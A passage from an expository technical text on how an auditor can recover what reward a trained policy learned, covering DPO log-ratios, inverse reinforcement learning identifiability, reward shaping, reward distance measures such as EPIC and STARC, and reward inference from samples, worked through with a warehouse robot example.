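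An auditor needs the same formula in reverse, because she knows the probabilities and wants the reward. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that is the same for every action in a given situation. This term cancels when the auditor compares two of those actions.

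Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method, DPO, on this reversed formula. The forward version is older, and Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, credit it to papers from 2007 and 2019. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. They replace each reward with its log-ratio, so the unknown term drops out, and train the policy directly on pairs of a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ by lowering

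$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right).$$

DPO never creates a separate reward function, so the log-ratio is the only reward to inspect. This loses little generality, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward that fits their model of how people choose, some policy's log-ratio represents it, apart from the term that all actions share.

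An auditor can find out which aisle the updated robot favors when the light is on, but because of that missing term, she can't find out whether it would rather be in a lit warehouse or a dark one. Tasks with several steps add further ambiguity. These include a language model's reply, which *From r to Q* (2024) treats as a series of actions, one per token.

### What the warehouse robot learned

Suppose that before the corrections the robot took the short aisle with probability 0.8 in every situation, and that $\beta$ is 1. The auditor queries the updated policy offline, including in the situations that never came up during the corrections:

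| Situation | Probability of short aisle, before | Probability of short aisle, after | Increase in the odds of the long aisle | Long aisle's gain in reward over the short one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in short aisle, light on | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 times | 2.77 |
| Short aisle empty, light on | 0.8 | 0.25 | 12 times | 2.48 |
| Worker in short aisle, light off | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 times | 0.54 |

The gain is the log-ratio of the long aisle minus the log-ratio of the short one. In the top row, this is log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or 2.77. The light alone produces about nine tenths of that gain and the worker alone about a fifth, so the robot has mostly learned to avoid the light.

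Even the 0.54 may have nothing to do with the worker. The auditor can check this by querying the remaining situation, an empty aisle with the light off. If the gain there is also 0.54, the update has made the robot slightly less likely to use the short aisle in general, whether or not a worker is there.

She should also keep the gain separate from the behavior. The bottom row shows a positive reward for avoiding the worker, but the robot still drives into the occupied aisle seven times out of ten. The log-ratio measures how far the update moved the policy, and this policy started with a strong preference for the short aisle. If the reference is instead a policy that picks either aisle with probability 0.5, the long aisle's reward in the bottom row is 0.85 *lower* than the short one's. An audit report has to name the reference, because a comparison with the policy before the update describes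 only that update, while a comparison with the 0.5 policy describes everything the robot has learned so far.

Not knowing $\beta$ matters less. If it were 0.1, every gain in the table would be a tenth as large, but the light's gain would still be more than four times the worker's. However, the derivation assumes that training reached the best possible policy. A system that updates its weights after every 16 samples may stop well before reaching it, and then the log-ratio also depends on how long training ran.

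A large log-ratio also doesn't prove that anyone wanted the behavior to change. Hu and colleagues show that DPO and many similar methods can't improve a policy where it was poor without also changing it where it was already right. Suppose people choose the short aisle over the long one 80% of the time when the short aisle is empty and unlit, and the robot already does the same. DPO fits its log-ratios to these choices and adds them to the robot's existing preference. With $\beta$ at 1, the odds of the short aisle rise from 4 to 16, and its probability from 0.8 to 0.94. An auditor would find a gain of 1.39 in the log-odds of the short aisle, which matches people's preference, but nobody had asked the robot to take it more often.

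### When nobody optimized a reward

The formula needs only two sets of probabilities, so an auditor can use it on any policy, as the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. This includes policies that learned by imitation, such as HG-DAgger's, whose training uses neither a reward nor a penalty for leaving the reference policy. If the probability of the short aisle again falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the formula still gives 2.77. But here the number only restates the change in behavior. It is the reward that training with such a penalty would have needed to produce the same change, and the auditor has to choose $\beta$ herself. The same caution applies to PHIL, whose preference loss contains no reference policy.

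Some researchers think this understates what a model learns from imitation. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that imitation training, like DPO, is a special case of searching for an implicit reward, although in imitation training the term that ties the policy to its reference is constant and has no effect. In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues prove that for text, the usual imitation loss is equivalent to the objective of one form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior. They conclude that a model trained on examples has also learned a reward for each token. To calculate it, they take the log-ratio of the token's probability under the finished model to its probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training.

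In one example from Li and colleagues, someone earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. When they changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the log-ratio was low at exactly the wrong digit. They then used these scores to train four language models further, without any new examples, and the models improved on all four benchmarks. So the log-ratio of an imitation-trained model can contain useful information about quality.

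The proof shows that imitation and reward learning have the same best policy on the training examples. The auditor needs to know whether the policy will also act like a reward maximizer in situations the examples didn't cover, such as the dark aisle, and the proof doesn't establish that. It also assumes that the next state is the old text plus the chosen token, which is true for text generation but not for a robot, whose next state also depends on where people walk.

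*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) describes the properties the log-ratio should have to serve as a reward for an imitation-trained policy. It should be zero or positive for actions the expert took, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in situations without expert examples. The last condition holds only if the policy returns to its starting probabilities in those situations, so Watson and colleagues designed neural networks that approximately do this. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapted the method to larger robot policies.

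Watson and colleagues want the reward to be zero outside the examples because they later train the robot with it, and a stray value there could teach the robot something wrong. An auditor is looking for those stray values. If all the corrections came from an aisle with both a worker and a light, the gain of 2.48 for the light alone is a stray value and the most important number in the table.

### Separating one update from the next

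An agent that keeps learning goes through many policies. If $\pi_0$ is the first and $\pi_n$ the latest, the log-ratios of the updates between them add up:

$$\log \frac{\pi_n(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{\pi_{k-1}(a \mid s)}.$$

Every policy between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. If $\beta$ is the same for every update, the rewards for the individual updates add up to the reward for the whole sequence, and an auditor with the saved checkpoints can calculate what each update contributed. The log that Pathak and Krishna describe would be enough for this, since it includes a copy of the policy from before every update.

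Suppose the warehouse robot reached its present state in three updates:

| Policy | Short aisle, worker alone | Long aisle's gain from this update | Short aisle, light alone | Long aisle's gain from this update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | | 0.8 | |
| After update 1 | 0.6 | +0.98 | 0.75 | +0.29 |
| After update 2 | 0.65 | −0.21 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| After update 3 | 0.7 | −0.23 | 0.25 | +1.50 |
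| Total | | 0.54 | | 2.48 |

The robot learned mostly the right lesson about workers from the first update, but in the next two it partly unlearned this and learned to avoid the light. An auditor who compared only the first and last policies would conclude that it had never learned much about workers. With the updates separated, the auditor knows to look at the data for updates 2 and 3, and knows that restoring the checkpoint from after update 1 would remove most of the problem.

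The sum works whether each update penalizes distance from the previous policy or from the original one. In the first case, an update's log-ratio gives the reward for that update alone. In the second, it gives the change in the reward for everything learned so far. Watson and colleagues note that Jacq and colleagues derived a similar formula in 2019 for the step between two successive policies.

If the developers change $\beta$ between updates, the auditor can't calculate the total reward from the first and last policies alone. She also needs the intermediate checkpoints and the training settings. For example, if update 2 used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the others used 1, its log-ratio of 0.69 for the light would correspond to a reward of only 0.07, and the total reward for the light would be 1.86.

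### How implicit rewards perform on new cases

Most tests of implicit rewards measure whether they are good enough to train other models. Like tests of explicit rewards, they count how often the better of two replies gets the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. A developer who sees a poor result can switch to a separate reward model, but for an auditor the result is evidence about the agent, because the log-ratio is computed from the same probabilities that the agent uses to choose its actions.

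Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit rewards in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models of two to seven billion parameters on one of three preference datasets, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. On new examples from the same dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On five other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

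These differences are modest, but they matter for how an auditor picks test cases. If she holds back some of the operators' corrections and checks that the policy agrees with them, she is testing it on the kind of example where the two rewards did equally well. A policy can pass that test and still do worse on corrections from another site or another group of operators. She also can't use a reward model trained on the same corrections as a stand-in for the policy, because the reward model may generalize better.

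*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the cause. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The explicit reward calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, while the implicit reward uses the log-ratio. In a small experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Four replies that expressed agreement were labeled as better than four that expressed disagreement, and both rewards learned to rank these perfectly. After Razin and colleagues reworded the replies, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, almost always scoring the disagreement higher.

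Razin and colleagues explain that the implicit reward depends on the exact words. Raising the probability of one word in training can lower the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including synonyms. In a simplified setting with one-word replies and fixed internal representations, they prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on words not seen in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

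The tests on larger datasets used six language models of one to eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat replies, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
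| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, however, the implicit reward was clearly better at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. An auditor therefore can't just reduce her trust in what she reads from the log-ratios by a fixed amount. She has to test those readings under the kinds of change that the agent will meet, which for a language model include rewordings of the same request and reply.

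Something similar could mislead the auditor of a robot, although Razin and colleagues tested only language models. Suppose the robot can reach the long aisle by turning left or right, and the operator always turned left. Before the corrections, with the worker and the light present, the probabilities were 0.8 for the short aisle and 0.1 for each turn. Now they are 0.2 for the short aisle, 0.78 for left and 0.02 for right. The right turn's log-ratio is −1.61 and the short aisle's is −1.39, so the right turn looks worse than driving at the worker. The auditor can avoid this error by adding up the probabilities of actions that have the same result before taking the ratio. The two turns together went from 0.2 to 0.8, which gives the familiar gain of 2.77 over the short aisle. For a language model, the auditor can't list every wording, but she can sample many replies from both policies and compare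 how often the replies agree, refuse or ask a question.

In another experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer correct answers to a puzzle that asks for a route through a graph, visiting every point once and returning to the start. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route than for a wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route itself. The log-ratio measures relative change, so an answer can gain a lot of reward while remaining very unlikely. At a $\beta$ of 1, a gain of 2.77 could mean that the right answer's probability rose from one in a million to 16 in a million. An auditor who finds that the implicit reward is highest for the safe action still has to check how often the agent takes it.

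All these tests score complete replies. An auditor may also want to know which step of a long run the agent learned to avoid, which is harder to determine. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training on final outcomes constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over a whole response. A three-step response with a total of 2 could have log-ratios of 2, 0 and 0, or of −3, 1 and 4, and such training does not distinguish between them. The values for single steps may therefore reflect formatting or another accidental feature of successful responses.

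Gao and colleagues keep the log-ratio but train its running average, at every point in a response, to predict whether the response will end in a correct answer. They tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to locate the mistakes in worked mathematics problems. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the new method scored 39.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, while two earlier kinds of implicit reward scored 27.8 and 25.4. With eight billion parameters, the new method scored 45.6 and the earlier ones 42.4 and 42.2. But when the task was to pick the best of several complete answers, the larger model scored 46.8% with the new method and 46.7% with both of the earlier ones.

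An auditor can't add this training to a policy already in use without changing the policy. She can still rely more on the total for a complete run than on the value for any one step, unless she knows that training constrained the steps as well. Training doesn't always constrain the total either. *VIMPO* (2026) trains a language model so that the sum of its log-ratios over a response follows the final reward, while plain imitation has no such target. If a step looks suspicious, she can replace it, let both the old and the updated policy continue from there, and see whether the outcome changes. She should repeat this test after each update, because whether a step leads to success also depends on what the agent does next.

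## Why a policy does not determine a single reward

Testing the worker and the light separately can show which one the warehouse robot learned to avoid. But some pairs of rewards lead to the same action probabilities in every situation, so an auditor could know the whole policy and still have no evidence for one reward over the other. She can use a Bayesian method to assign a probability to each, but the odds between them will stay the same as in her prior.

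### Scale and shaping

The simplest such ambiguity is scale. The formula for the best policy contains the reward only as $r/\beta$, so doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. A statement like "the penalty for passing a worker is 500" therefore means little on its own. "The robot will take up to 500 extra seconds to avoid passing a worker" is better, because doubling the reward doubles both the penalty for passing a worker and the penalty for each second, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

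*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) recount in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward loses in value for each step of delay. With $\gamma$ at 1, the agent gains a state's potential on entering and gives it back on leaving. If the final state has a potential of 0, everything cancels over a complete run except the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

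Suppose the robot can go from A to its goal through either B or C, and $\gamma$ is 1. A and the goal have a potential of 0, and so does C:

| Reward | A to B | B to goal | Total through B | A to C | C to goal | Total through C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Shaped, potential of B is 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Shaped, potential of B is −20 | −20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

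All three rewards support the same choices. An auditor who read only the first step would conclude from the second row that the robot assigns B a positive value, and from the third that it assigns B a negative one. If B is the long aisle, she might report that the robot has learned to value the long aisle, when its only goal is to deliver the box.

If the robot valued B itself, it would return there to collect the reward again, or prefer a route through B to an otherwise equally good one. Under the second row, going from A to B and back gives rewards of 5 and then −5, so the robot gains nothing from the trip. The auditor can therefore find out which complete routes the robot prefers, but not at which step the reward arrives.

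Ng and colleagues also showed that shaping is the only term one can add to any reward, in any environment, without changing the best policy.

### What the log-ratio measures over several steps

The previous section read rewards from the log-ratio of a single choice. When choices follow one another, the log-ratio also includes what the agent expects to happen later. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, less the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The same derivation as before then gives

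$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) derive essentially this equation for a reference policy that gives every action the same probability. The right-hand side is the action's *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the agent's overall prospects in that state. This advantage is also the original reward shaped with $V$ as the potential.

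Under the original reward in the table, with $\beta$ at 1 and a reference policy that picks B and C with probability 0.5 each, the trained robot goes to B with probability about 0.95. The log-ratio for B is 3 higher than the one for C, although moving to either has a reward of 0. At B the only possible move is to the goal, so its probability is 1 under both policies and its log-ratio is 0, although it has a reward of 10. Treating the log-ratios as rewards would therefore give the wrong answer both for the choice between B and C and for the move to the goal.

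The same caution applies to the warehouse figures. With the light off, the long aisle gained 0.54 when a worker was in the short one. Some or all of that gain could come from the robot having learned to value a charger at the far end of the long aisle.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024) that explicit rewards trained on human preferences may involve the same confusion. Such training usually assumes that people prefer whichever stretch of behavior contains more reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal, and a person compares two stretches of two steps each, one heading straight for the goal and the other moving away from it. Both total −2 points, so the usual model predicts that people will choose either one equally often. If people instead add up the advantages,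 the stretches score 0 and −4, and they will tend to choose the one that heads for the goal. In an earlier study, the group found that the advantage model fit a set of human choices better. If people do choose this way, the usual training produces a network that estimates advantages, and developers then use its estimates as rewards.

Knox and colleagues prove that treating the network's output as a reward would do no harm if the network learned the advantages of a perfect planner exactly. The best action in each state would then have an advantage of 0, and no action would have a higher one, so an agent would get the highest possible total, 0, by taking the best action every time.

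Errors in the network can do harm, though. People compare stretches of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's score doesn't affect how well the scores fit their choices, but it does affect an agent that can decide when to finish. If some loop has a total score above zero, the agent does best by circling forever, and if every loop scores below zero, it will finish even when it should carry on. Over 1,080 training runs in small grid worlds, this rule was highly predictive of whether using the scores as rewards did better or worse than taking the action with the highest score. Shifting the scores so that the best action in each state had exactly 0 removed the difference in all 90 grids tested. The preferences were generated from advantages, so these experiments can't show whether people judge this way.

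A high score from an explicit reward network may mean "a good move from here" rather than "a good thing to have happened". An auditor should be wary of adding up these scores to predict whether an agent would rather finish its task or keep going.

### What the theorems establish

Ng and Russell described the problem in 2000 for agents that always take the best action. As Cao and colleagues recount, Ng and Russell identified a class of rewards that fit a given policy. Even a constant reward fits, because it makes every action equally good. They then picked the reward that most clearly separated the observed policy from its alternatives, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence about the agent.

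Action probabilities contain more information, since they also show how much better one action is than another. Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much remains unknown. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. If every action has some probability, there is exactly one reward,

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

for which the observed policy is the best one and the chosen numbers are the true values of the states. In the warehouse, four situations with two aisles each make eight unknown rewards. The policy supplies one independent probability per situation, so four numbers remain free. Setting them all to zero makes the reward equal to $\beta$ times the log-probability, which amounts to assuming that the agent never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues note that many methods for inferring rewards make this assumption tacitly.

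Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far different kinds of data can determine a reward, even with unlimited observations. They allow the reward to depend on an action's outcome, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose the short aisle lies around a blind corner, and a worker is in it half the time. One reward subtracts 500 points when the robot meets a worker. Another subtracts 250 points whenever the robot turns into the aisle. Both average −290 for the short aisle, including the 40 seconds of travel, so training on either produces the same policy. The robot may have learned to avoid people or to avoid the aisle, and we can't tell which from its action probabilities.

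If $\beta$ is known, a policy whose probabilities follow the advantages determines the reward up to shaping and this redistribution between outcomes. A policy that shows only the best actions is consistent with many more rewards, because it fits any reward that keeps those actions best. Skalse and colleagues point out that most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants an agent that does well in the same environment.

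### When the environment changes

Now suppose the warehouse becomes quieter, and a worker is in the short aisle only 5% of the time. Under the penalty for meeting people, the short aisle scores −40 − 25 = −65 on average, better than the long aisle's −70. Under the penalty for the aisle itself, it still scores −290. The two rewards now favor different aisles, although both fit the old behavior perfectly. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a change in the environment alters what an action leads to, a reward that fitted the old behavior can give that action any average score in the new environment.

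Rewards can also diverge even when outcomes are certain. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach three states. It has correctly learned which is best but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Nobody notices the mistake until the best state becomes unreachable and the agent goes to the worst one.

The ambiguity about the reward matters less for a frozen policy, because the auditor can query the policy directly about a new situation. It matters more for an agent that plans or continues to train on a score, because the agent's policy will adapt to a new environment in a way that depends on its reward.

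But a changed environment can also help the auditor. Suppose that at A, turning left leads to B and turning right leads to C, and the log-ratio is 3 higher for left than for right. Someone then swaps the two corridors and retrains the robot on the same reward. If the difference becomes −3, its average over the two layouts is 0, so the turns themselves are worth the same and the robot preferred left because of where it led. If the difference is still 3, the robot values the left turn itself.

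Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in the right ways. If they are too similar, small errors in the probabilities can become large errors in the reward. In the example with the original layout, a robot with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 would show a difference of 2.7, and one with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 would show 1.5. A line through these two points gives 0 at a $\gamma$ of 0, which is the difference in immediate reward. This method requires the auditor to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the auditor assumes the wrong ones, the true reward may not be among those that fit.

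The result also depends on how the agents choose their actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theory to other penalties that keep a policy's choices spread out, but not to agents that always take the best action. Each agent must also have adapted to its own environment. A frozen robot that can't see that someone has swapped the corridors will turn left in both layouts, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it values turning left.

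### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An auditor may want to know how close a reconstructed reward is to one she has written, such as "save time and avoid people". Comparing them number by number doesn't work, because the three rows in the table have very different numbers but support the same choices. She needs a distance that can be zero even when the rewards have different values. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this a pseudometric.

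Gleave and colleagues propose one called EPIC. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Any shaping added to $R$ cancels out, because every potential appears in this formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation does not depend on scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1.

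The auditor needs to be able to query both rewards on any step, including physically impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate on impossible steps because they are so far from its training data. The measured distance also depends on which steps she includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except at a rarely visited spot, where it gave more reward than at the real goal. The distance was 0.017 when they took the steps from random movement, 0.00005 when they took them from an expert, and 0.397 when they used a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. In the warehouse, a comparison based only on runs with both a worker and a light would put "avoid people"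 and "avoid lights" at a distance of zero.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimizing one reward instead of the other, even in environments it hasn't seen, as long as the chosen steps cover what the agents do. The limit is loose because it includes a factor of $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,600 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares rewards within one environment. One version replaces each reward with its advantages under a fixed policy, such as moving at random. For every row of the table, the advantage is then 1.5 for going to B, −1.5 for going to C, and 0 for the last steps. This removes shaping and the redistribution between outcomes. Dividing the advantages by their overall size removes scale, and the results can then be compared using an ordinary distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that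 this distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and that it bounds the worst possible loss from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

STARC seems the better choice for log-ratios. A log-ratio contains an average over what the robot's actions led to in its old environment, and EPIC is designed to leave the environment out. The EPIC distance between a reward and the log-ratios produced by training on it can therefore be positive, while the STARC distance would be zero. But a STARC distance applies only to the environment used to compute it, and the auditor needs samples of what actions lead to there. The estimates can also be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward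 and a shaped copy of itself, where the true distance was 0 and the maximum possible was 2. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, so the estimates were still useful for ranking.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

All these results assume that the auditor knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in their work on identifiability that real demonstrations rarely satisfy such assumptions. If the agent plans badly, the auditor can mistake its errors for preferences.

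Suppose the route through C gives 3 points and then 4, instead of 0 and then 7. This change is only potential shaping, so a robot that plans ahead still goes through B for its 10 points. A robot that looks only one step ahead sees 3 points at C and 0 at B, so it goes to C. An auditor who assumes that this robot plans well has to explain its choice with a preference, such as a dislike of B worth at least 3 points. No behavior rules out every such explanation. At the extreme, a robot that always takes the best action under one reward behaves exactly like a robot that always takes the worst action under the opposite reward.

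The auditor can narrow down the explanations by changing something that should matter only to an agent making a mistake. If she makes the 10 points arrive on the first step, for example by moving the packing station to B, the short-sighted robot will switch to B, but a robot that dislikes B by more than 3 points will keep going to C. A robot that drives at workers behind a shelf may not care about people, or its camera may not see them. She can find out which by having a worker stand in plain view, provided the robot can't reach him.

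If an operator misjudges a distance and takes over when the robot is in no danger, the robot may learn to keep too far away from shelves. It will then act exactly like a robot whose operator wanted the extra distance, so the auditor has to look at the original correction or ask the person who made it.

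## Inferring a reward from samples of behaviour

An outside auditor may see only what the agent does, not its probabilities. If the developers also let her use the version from before the update, she can collect an output from each version on the same prompts and fit a reward that scores the updated version's outputs higher.

Suppose she runs each version of the warehouse robot 100 times with the worker and the light present. The old version takes the short aisle with probability 0.8 and the updated one with probability 0.2. If she pairs the runs at random, she will see about 64 pairs in which the old robot took the short aisle and the new one took the long aisle, 4 in which they did the reverse, and 32 in which they chose the same aisle. The ratio of 64 to 4 is 16, and its logarithm is 2.77, the same gain she would have calculated from the probabilities.

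In general, an auditor without access to probabilities can estimate the log-ratio between the updated and old policies by fitting a reward to samples from each. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which gives the probability that output $o^+$ is better than output $o^-$ as $\sigma(R(o^+) - R(o^-))$. When every $o^+$ comes from the updated policy and every $o^-$ from the old one, the reward that best fits an unlimited number of pairs is the log-ratio, up to a constant for each prompt. The estimate is therefore as hard to interpret as the log-ratio itself, and it has two further sources of error, the limited number of samples and the functional form the auditor assumes for the reward.

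### Maximum-margin rewards

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to two language models that had learned to avoid toxic text. Both came from the open Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The reward is $R(o) = w \cdot h(o) + b$, where $h(o)$ is the base model's internal representation of the text $o$, and fitting changes only $w$ and $b$. If $x = R(o^+) - R(o^-)$ is the margin between the two texts in a pair, the loss is $-x$ when the reward puts the pair in the right order and $-2x$ when it doesn't, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is twice as large for a pair in the wrong order.

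In a small demonstration, the 70-million-parameter model completed short sentences with an adjective. Feedback training cut the number of toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 outputs to none. The reward that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered from the outputs had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true reward, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The main experiments gave higher figures but reveal less about auditing. The pairs came from 1,500 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or non-toxic, which stood in for a model's outputs before and after ideal training. The recovered rewards correctly classified 84.15% of 500 other comments with the smaller model and 88.52% with the larger one. This mainly shows that a linear reward can learn toxicity from Pythia's representations. A breakdown of the errors implies lower accuracies, about 75% and 85%. The smaller model's reward missed half the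 toxic comments, and the larger model's misjudged about a quarter of the harmless ones.

An auditor also needs to know how closely the inferred reward matches the true reward the model learned from, which accuracy on human labels doesn't quite measure. The reward inferred for the larger model agreed with the true reward on only 72% of the comments, and on 14.6% it matched the human label where the true reward didn't. The inferred reward is therefore a useful toxicity classifier but a less accurate account of what the model had learned from.

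Joselowitz and colleagues also tried demonstrations from feedback training that had hardly reduced toxicity. The reward inferred for the smaller model classified every comment as non-toxic. An auditor should check that the two sets of outputs differ before fitting a reward, because the method returns one even when almost nothing changed.

Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the rewards from 60 successive rounds of fitting. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well but assigned very different scores, with some giving toxic comments large penalties and others giving harmless comments large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, since a developer can choose the version that suits her. For an auditor, some of these differences are meaningless, because adding a constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for harmless text.

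### Concentrating on the pairs that the reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, argue that easy pairs reveal little about a reward. Their method concentrates on failures, the pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. The reward has two parts, one trained on all the pairs and a correction trained only on the failures. At each step, the software marks a pair as a failure if its margin is below a threshold, then requires a larger margin for it than for the other pairs. If the texts have labels, the software can also mark any text whose score contradicts its label.

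Patel and colleagues prove that fewer rewards satisfy these stricter margin requirements. But doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so any reward that orders every pair correctly can meet a stricter requirement if its weights are scaled up enough. Unless something limits the size of the weights, the stricter requirements exclude small weights without excluding any more rankings of the texts.

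A failure can also occur by chance rather than by mistake. In the warehouse, the 4 reversed pairs are expected by chance because the new robot still takes the short aisle one time in five. The Bradley–Terry model allows for such pairs, but a method that concentrates on them will underestimate how strongly the robot has learned to avoid the aisle.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on toxicity with 20,000 pairs for each family of models. The table gives their results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The F1 score measures how well the reward identifies toxic text and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The distance from the true reward is a simplified form of STARC that compares the scores of individual texts and is 0 for a perfect match. "Maximum entropy" is their name for a method that uses the Bradley–Terry loss.

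| Method | How it finds failures | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | doesn't look for them | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin | labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin | margins only | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | doesn't look for them | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy | labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy | margins only | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues report figures in which the versions without labels end up farthest from the reward that trained the model, although they write that these versions come closest to it. These versions are nevertheless the best at recognizing toxic text. An auditor who doesn't know what the agent learned has no labels, so she would have to use these versions.

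### The Alignment Auditor

The methods so far return one reward, with no indication of how many others would fit as well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, calculate a probability distribution over rewards instead. Each text becomes a list of features $\phi(o)$, the average of the language model's internal states over the text, and its reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(o)$. The auditor starts with a *prior*, her beliefs about the weights before she sees any data. Here it is a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, with the same spread for every weight. If $\Delta\phi = \phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-)$, the probability of the observed order in one pair is

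$$P(o^+ \succ o^- \mid \theta) = \sigma(\alpha\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi),$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed number that sets how sharply the comparison depends on the rewards. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs, and then by the prior, gives the *posterior*, the updated distribution over weights, apart from a constant.

This posterior has no simple formula, so Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian $q$ that has a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each weight and treats the weights as independent. The software adjusts these numbers to maximize

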